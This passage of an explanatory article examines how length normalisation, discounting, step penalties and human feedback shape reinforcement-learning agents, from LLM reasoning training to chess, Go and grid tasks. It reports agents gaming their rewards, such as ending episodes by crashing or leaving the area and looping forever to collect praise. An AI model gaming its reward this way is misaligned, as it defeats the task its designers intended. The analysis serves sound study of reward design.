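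Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the token limit, instead of by each answer's length. They compared it with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both algorithms as rewards rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after rewards levelled off. On the test questions, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was no lower. However, Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

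Other work supports the explanation. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a simpler training method and found that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training only on right ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists the division as one of GRPO's known biases. However, removing the bias does not necessarily change accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training only on right answers with training only on wrong ones, and found similar performance trends with GRPO and with Liu and colleagues' corrected version.

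Dividing by an answer's length biases the update, because the correct update does not divide by length. Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer answer also has more token scores to add up, so the division alone does not determine how length affects training. This is true of the totals, which is why both wrong answers in the example end at −1, but it does not remove the bias.

### When every answer is wrong

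Fatemi and colleagues offer their own explanation, arguing that negative rewards make a model's answers longer and positive rewards make them shorter. In their PPO experiments, the checker gives 1 for a correct answer in the required box, −0.5 for a wrong answer in a box and −1 for an answer without a box.

Their argument starts from the way PPO assigns credit. When the final reward differs from the critic's estimate by R, PPO passes this difference back to earlier tokens and multiplies it by a number λ for each token of distance. With λ at its usual value of 0.95, the shares add up to about 20R in any long answer. The code then averages over the answer's T tokens. If the critic's estimates barely change from one token to the next, the result is

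loss ≈ −20R/T

For R = −0.5, the loss is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. For R = 1, the loss at those lengths is −0.02 and −0.002. Because training minimizes the loss, Fatemi and colleagues conclude that it favours long answers when R is negative and short ones when R is positive.

This result depends on the same division that Liu and colleagues criticized. Without it, the total would be about 20R at any length. A low loss on a long answer also does not by itself make long answers more likely, because training changes token probabilities and cannot change the length of an answer the model has already written.

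Fatemi and colleagues tested their explanation by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on four problems it never solved. Every attempt received −0.5, so without a discount the reward did not favor longer answers. The answers still grew longer as the loss fell, so the growth must have come from the algorithm. The link between length and loss is weaker evidence for their particular explanation, because the formula gives longer answers a smaller loss regardless of why they grew.

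PPO made the model's answers longer, but in another run on four unsolvable problems, GRPO shortened the same model's answers to fewer than 80 tokens. The model could not improve its reward by changing the length of its answers in either run. Under GRPO, every answer in a group earned the same reward, so all scores were zero and only the penalty for moving away from the original model remained. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that short answers incur less of this penalty.

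Discounting a negative reward would give a model that cannot solve the question an incentive to keep writing, because delaying the penalty shrinks it. If a wrong answer earns −0.5 and γ = 0.9999, the return is −0.452 after 1,000 tokens and −0.184 after 10,000. Ayoub and colleagues avoid this by giving wrong answers a reward of 0.

Fatemi and colleagues also used their theory to shorten answers without a discount or length penalty. They trained two reasoning models with PPO on just eight MATH problems that the models could sometimes solve. Average answer length fell by 54 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 40 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model. On the difficult AIME 2024 test, for example, the smaller model's average answer length fell from 12,104 to 6,752 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 32.5 to 30.0 per cent.

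They describe this as preserving accuracy. Average accuracy rose slightly, but that was because the two models gained 12.5 and 7.4 points on a multiple-choice science test. Both models lost between 1.2 and 3.2 points on each of the three mathematics tests. A model can therefore do without much of its long reasoning, but halving the length in these runs slightly reduced accuracy on the mathematics tests.

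### Charging for failed attempts

A more direct way to shorten answers is to subtract a fixed amount, c, for every token. Ayoub and colleagues call a small token penalty equivalent to discounting in their setting. That holds if the model always succeeds, but not if it sometimes fails. With p as the probability of success, the expected returns are

penalty: p − c × (average length of all answers)

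discount: about p − (1 − γ) × p × (average length of correct answers)

The discount formula is a slightly simplified version of the earlier approximation for γ close to 1. A failed attempt earns 0 under the discount regardless of its length, but under the penalty its total reward falls the longer it lasts.

Wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones. Fatemi and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to 500 MATH problems averaged 3,204 tokens when correct and 10,436 when wrong. At a penalty of 0.00005 per token, the average correct answer would lose 0.16 in reward and the average wrong one 0.52. They take this gap in length as evidence that concise reasoning goes with accuracy, but hard questions could produce both long answers and mistakes.

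On a hard question, the penalty can make guessing better than a full attempt. Suppose an attempt takes 4,000 tokens and succeeds 10 per cent of the time, while a guess takes 100 tokens and never succeeds. With a penalty of 0.00005 per token, the attempt is worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 and the guess −0.005, so guessing is better. With a discount of 0.99995 per token and no penalty, the attempt is worth about 0.08 and the guess 0, so the attempt is better.

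Fatemi and colleagues give the same warning. They add that one penalty can hardly suit all problems, since some need much longer answers than others. They also argue that discounting may make the reward at the end of a very long chain of reasoning too small for the model to learn from. They did not test these points in an experiment. Their results on AIME and those of Ayoub and colleagues come from other methods, so they don't show how much an explicit penalty reduces accuracy on hard problems.

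GRPO can amplify even a tiny length penalty. Suppose it samples two wrong answers to a question, one with 500 tokens and one with 1,500. Their rewards differ only because of the length penalty, and GRPO's scaling turns that difference into scores of +1 and −1, whether the penalty is 0.001 or 0.000001 per token. *EFRame* (2025) points out that this rewards wrong answers for being short, and recommends rewards that depend only on correctness where possible. A small penalty chosen to protect accuracy may therefore have a large effect on the hardest questions.

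*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) applies the length reward only to correct answers. Shorter correct answers earn more, and every correct answer earns at least a minimum amount. As with MiniGrid's reward, the model gains nothing by giving up, but it may still skip a check that would have made a correct answer slightly more likely.

### Potentials for multi-step tool use

Language models can also act in an environment over many turns, for instance by searching a simulated shop for a product. Each step is then a whole action, such as opening a page, and the reward still comes only at the end. If an attempt fails, an algorithm that relies on this reward gives the useful actions no more credit than the mistakes.

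Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PGPO*, address this by using the potential difference from reward shaping. They sample several attempts at the same task and look for points where the model saw exactly the same observation. The potential of an observation is the average return the attempts earned from that point on. An action's raw score is the potential of the next observation minus that of the current one.

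If an action takes the model from an observation with a potential of 0.2 to one with a potential of 0.6, the action's raw score is 0.4, even if the attempt later fails. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the model has to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. In one failed attempt, it opens the closed cabinet. In another, it wastes a turn by going to the cabinet when it is already there. Opening the cabinet gets more credit based on the potentials.

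The raw scores still cancel in the way that makes potential-based shaping safe. For the last action, Zheng and colleagues replace the next potential with the actual final reward. With their default of γ = 1, the scores in one attempt therefore sum to the final reward minus the potential of the first observation, whatever happens in between.

The later stages of the method break this cancellation. The algorithm compares each score with those of other actions taken from the same observation and divides the result by their standard deviation. It then gives the scores more weight on tasks with a low success rate and adds them to another measure of each action's value. Zheng and colleagues state that they use potentials as a training signal and do not claim that their method preserves the best policy.

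Its reliability depends instead on how well the potentials predict success. If two situations produce the same text but follow different earlier actions, such as whether the model has already heated the mug, the method gives both the same potential. It may then credit an action that helps in only one of them. Zheng and colleagues report strong results compared with other methods that learn from groups of attempts, both in the simulated shop and in a text-based household. Their formula also divides by the total number of steps in all attempts, so the length of a failed attempt does not dilute its penalty as it would in GRPO.

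## Evidence from practice: game-playing programs and people who design rewards

Programs that learn chess or Go by playing against themselves usually train only on the game's result, so they are a natural place to look for dawdling outside small grid worlds. Reports from working systems can prove that a behaviour occurs, but not how often.

### Games that are already won

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by self-play. When Leela is a queen ahead, almost any sensible move still wins. If only the result counts, these moves have nearly the same value, so the reward does not favour the fastest checkmate.

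Chess has its own loose time limit. A player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. So a program with a won position can shuffle its pieces for 49 moves, push a pawn to restart the count, and shuffle again.

Users noticed something like this. In a computer-chess forum thread titled *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match*, one user describes set-ups in which Leela starts the game and Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, takes over at an agreed point. The thread is weak evidence, showing that some users found the problem annoying enough to work around but not establishing its cause.

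Leela's developers later added an extra neural network output that could help and that AlphaZero did not have. Haque et al. (2021), who tested Leela on chess endgames, describe this output, the "moves left head", as predicting how many single moves remain in the game.

If a program uses this prediction only to break ties between moves with the same chance of winning, it finishes sooner and takes no extra risk. If it instead subtracts a little value for every expected move, the prediction acts as a step cost. The program would then choose a 98 per cent chance of winning in 20 moves over a 99 per cent chance of winning in 60 if it subtracted more than 0.00025 of a win per move.

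In Go, a reward for winning alone usually leaves the margin of victory open, rather than the number of moves. The player with the higher score wins, and a margin of half a point counts the same as a margin of 50. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, played moves late in the game that gave up points, because its reward covered only winning and losing.

KataGo, an open-source Go program, has a secondary objective of maximising its score. In *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street, its developer credits this for KataGo's strength in handicap games, where it starts at a great disadvantage. According to the post, other programs trained in the style of AlphaZero play these games badly. A likely reason is that when defeat or victory is nearly certain, a program that considers only its chance of winning gives every move almost the same value. The score still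 distinguishes good moves from bad ones in these positions.

Sheppard (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a message to a mailing list for Go programmers, recalls two remedies older than KataGo. One changes the komi, the points White receives for moving second, whenever the program's estimated chance of winning leaves a range such as 40 to 60 per cent, so that the program plays as if the game were close. The other bases 90 per cent of the value on winning or losing and 10 per cent on the final margin, passed through an S-shaped curve so that huge margins add little. Sheppard groups KataGo's method with the second.

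Sheppard calls this second remedy a tiebreaker, but it can also make the program give up a few percentage points of winning chance for a bigger margin. Suppose a safe move wins for certain and averages 0.6 on the margin curve, which gives it a value of 0.9 + 0.06 = 0.96. A riskier move that averages 0.9 on the curve is worth more if its chance of winning is above 96.7 per cent.

Sheppard nevertheless describes the method as risk-averse, and the shape of the curve supports this when the program is ahead. The curve flattens as the lead grows, so losing ten points lowers its value more than gaining ten points raises it. When the program is behind, the curve bends the other way and favours gambles.

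### Ending the episode to escape the costs

Two widely repeated stories describe agents that gave up. Both are anecdotes.

Irpan (2018), a researcher at Google Brain, tells the first story in an essay on the difficulties of deep reinforcement learning. A coworker was training an agent to navigate a room, and the episode ended without penalty if the agent left the permitted area. The agent learned to leave because, in Irpan's words, "negative reward was plentiful, positive reward was too hard to achieve". Irpan gives no reward figures. He says he heard this and similar stories secondhand and has seen no videos of the behaviour, but he finds it plausible.

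Without figures, the story fits two explanations. The costs may have been so high that leaving was the best policy, just as jumping into the pit is best when the step cost is high. Or the agent may have failed to learn a better policy.

*The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing about AI, relays an article about a game in which a wolf hunts sheep. The wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for hitting a boulder and lost 0.1 for every second of delay. After 20,000 rounds of training, it was worse at catching sheep and had learned to run into the boulder, which killed it.

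With these rewards, hitting the boulder at once is a poor choice for a competent wolf. It earns −1, while catching a sheep after t seconds earns 10 − 0.1t, which is more for any t below 110. But a wolf that catches nothing loses more than 1 once ten seconds have passed.

How often the wolf must succeed for chasing to be better than crashing depends on the length of a round. Suppose a round lasts 60 seconds and a successful chase takes 20. A chase that succeeds with probability p is then worth 8p − 6(1 − p) on average, which exceeds the −1 for crashing only if p is above about 36 per cent. A beginner that succeeds less often does better by crashing, but crashing early cuts short its practice at hunting.

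This agrees with a video in which the designer, who goes by Sdust, blamed the crash on too little training. With more training, the wolf did learn to catch the sheep. The crash was therefore probably a stage in learning, although many readers on the Chinese web took it as a rational response to a hopeless job.

The penalty for hitting the boulder was also small. In the 60-second round above, a wolf that never catches anything loses 6, so crashing at once is worse than chasing in vain only if the penalty is above 6.

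### Rewards tuned to one discount factor

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed people designing reward functions, rather than relying on the anecdotes that reach the public when something goes visibly wrong. They first surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92 per cent of whom had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

Their test task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. This reward is sparse, because an untrained agent rarely eats, but it is not terminal-only.

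A designer chooses four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 such reward functions with Q-learning at γ = 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5. For each reward function and value of γ, they trained ten agents for 2,000 episodes and added up the true score over all of training.

The rankings of reward functions at different discount factors were almost unrelated. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8. Ties aside, this means that a randomly chosen pair of reward functions has the same order in both rankings about 53 or 54 per cent of the time. The other two pairs of discount factors gave correlations of 0.04 and 0.12, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11.

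One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was fed and not thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further runs, agents trained with it were fed on about 47 steps per episode at γ = 0.8, but only about 6 at γ = 0.99. One possible reason is that a reward of −1 on every step, continued forever, adds up to −5 at γ = 0.8 and −100 at γ = 0.99. If the agent's estimates start near zero, they must drop much more at the higher discount factor before the agent can tell good actions from bad.

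The score covers all of training, so it combines how fast an agent learns with how good its final policy is. It shows that a reward chosen at one discount factor may be a bad choice at another, but not whether the best policy changed.

Reward functions also failed to transfer between algorithms. Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms for 5,000 episodes each, using 107 functions written by participants in the study described next. Most correlations between algorithms were close to zero, and the highest was 0.25. With one function, a deep version of Q-learning kept the agent fed on about 46 steps per episode, while A2C almost never fed it. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 functions was the true score.

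### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people from four American research universities to solve Hungry Thirsty in a one-hour session. Seventeen were doctoral students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were master's students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. Each chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, including γ, and talked aloud while working. Each received $40, and the ten people whose agents scored highest received another $10.

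Any of the available algorithms could learn from the true score, so no participant needed to add a bonus for progress, but 97 per cent did. Participants tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions.

Booth and colleagues computed the optimal policy for each participant's final reward function, using the γ the participant had chosen, and compared its true score with that of the best policy for the task. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the functions led to the right behaviour, but only 47 per cent did when food and water were in opposite corners. More than half the participants had therefore written a reward function that led to the wrong behaviour in at least one layout.

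The usual cause was that people judged how good each situation was on its own. About this, 83 per cent of participants said something to that effect, while only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks reasonable.

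A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, and the agent is lucky enough to eat for ten steps before it gets thirsty. It earns 9 × 0.3 on the way there and 10 while eating, then loses 9 on the way back, for a total of 3.7 in 28 steps. That is about 0.13 a step, compared with about 0.3 for drinking. The 0.3 reward works like the small bonus per step that kept an agent away from its goal in the deterministic case.

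Participants did not always avoid the problem, even when they knew about it. One explained aloud that an agent given a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would stay at the water to collect that reward instead of looking for food. But that participant's reward function gave 0.5 for this state, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68 per cent) had overfitted their reward, meaning that they had tuned it to one algorithm or its settings. This figure deserves more caution than the 53 per cent with invalid rewards. A participant counted as overfitting if any function they had tried earlier beat their final one by four fed steps per 200-step episode, averaged over ten runs, under any of three standard algorithms, so there were many chances to find a difference. The bonus also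 depended on how well an agent did with the participant's own algorithm and settings, so tuning the reward to them was a sensible way to earn it.

The study covers one task, and most of its experts were students. The researchers calculated the faulty policies instead of waiting for an agent to learn them, so the evidence is about what designers overlook. They advise designers to write one reward that defines the task and another that they can adjust to aid training. They compare this with the discount factor, which also serves both purposes.

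### When people press the reward key

Some systems skip the written reward function and let a person reward the agent while it acts. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, asked how strongly such an agent should discount. (Both also worked on the study by Booth and colleagues, so the two sets of findings are not fully independent.)

People are generous with rewards. Knox and Stone looked at 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive the car in Mountain Car. In total, 45 of them gave more positive reward than negative, even though some of the Tetris agents played terribly. The other trainer gave equal amounts.

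Generous feedback can keep an agent from finishing a task that ends at a goal. If the agent collects more praise than criticism on each lap of a circle, it maximizes its undiscounted reward by circling forever, as with the bicycle's progress bonus. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. Discounting helps only if it is strong. A circuit that averages 0.5 a step has a discounted return of about 50 at γ = 0.99, 5 at γ = 0.9 and 0.5 at γ = 0, where only the next reward counts.

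Knox and Stone first tested this with recorded feedback. They used the sessions of 19 Mountain Car trainers to build 19 models, each predicting the reward that one trainer would give. They trained agents on these predictions at 15 discount factors, with a limit of 400 steps per episode. At γ = 1, the agents' final performance was the worst possible with all 19 models, and at γ = 0.99 with 18 of them. Agents at γ = 1 also collected more predicted human reward than agents at γ = 0, so they were succeeding at the objective they had been given. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and all five were moving in loops.

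However, the trainers had given this feedback to agents with γ = 0 and might have trained other agents differently. Knox and Stone therefore recruited people online to train a simulated robot on a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Each person pressed one key to reward the robot and another to punish it. The analysis included 42 people in five groups of seven to ten, and each group trained robots with a different discount factor. Training stopped when the robot had reached the goal five times or after 300 steps.

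Success fell steadily as γ rose. The share of robots that reached the goal all five times was higher at γ = 0 than at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) or γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03). The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 could have been due to chance. In 35 of the 42 cases, the person's feedback created at least one circuit that would trap an undiscounted agent.

Some trainers adapted. One person whose robot used γ = 0.9 reported that the reward key had little effect and only the punishment key worked. Among trainers whose robots reached the goal, those whose robots had higher discount factors gave less positive reward relative to negative. Even so, half of the people who gave mostly negative reward created a circuit.

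These results do not support using a low discount factor with a terminal-only reward. A human trainer gives feedback on what the robot has just done, so an agent with γ = 0 can learn from each comment. With a terminal-only reward, the same agent would have no reason to prefer one action over another until it was one step from the goal. Even with human feedback, an agent with a low γ learns which moves the trainer liked but not what goal those moves served, so it may not find another route if someone blocks the usual one.

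Knox and Stone (2014) later found a way to keep a longer horizon, described in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They made simple episodic tasks continue after the goal, so that reaching it no longer ended the rewards. This reduced the problem and in some cases removed it, and people could then train agents that looked ahead. Kostrikov and colleagues add a state after the end of an episode, which works for a similar reason.

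### Whether people like uncertain dates

Discounting also makes an agent prefer uncertain arrival times, as the theory of risk showed. Economists have tested whether people share this preference. *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) studies time lotteries, in which the prize is fixed and only the payment date is random. Under the standard model, which averages discounted utilities, a person must prefer a random date to a certain one with the same average delay.

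In their experiment, where the choices had real stakes, almost all participants violated this prediction at least some of the time. The result is about people's choices between payments and does not show how a trained agent behaves.

Discounting often implies only a slight preference for a random payment date over a fixed one with the same average. Suppose one payment arrives in exactly five weeks and another arrives in either one or nine weeks, with equal probability. At a discount factor of 0.98 a week, the payment with the random date is worth only about 0.3 per cent more. A mild wish to know when the money will arrive would be enough to reverse the choice, so the experiment does not show that people stop discounting when dates are uncertain.

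The conflict remains under hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists often find in people. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies the value of a reward after a delay t by 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. This curve is also convex, so a random date again has a higher expected discounted value than a fixed date with the same average delay.

DeJarnette and colleagues show that, in a broad class of models, a dislike of uncertain dates conflicts with stochastic impatience, another property that sounds reasonable. Suppose one coin toss decides between $20 today and $10 in a month, and another decides between $10 today and $20 in a month. Someone with stochastic impatience prefers the first, because it pairs the larger prize with the earlier date.

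They offer two solutions. One keeps stochastic impatience but gives up part of the standard rule for combining risks when payments fall in different periods. The other gives up stochastic impatience and needs only a simple extension of the standard model.

A designer who dislikes uncertain delays but trains an agent with a discount has therefore made the agent prefer them. At γ = 0.99 this preference was negligible in the earlier example, where delays were at most 18 steps, but it matters over hundreds of steps. With this discount, an agent values an even chance of arriving after 10 or 390 steps as highly as a certain arrival after about 77, although the gamble takes 200 steps on average.
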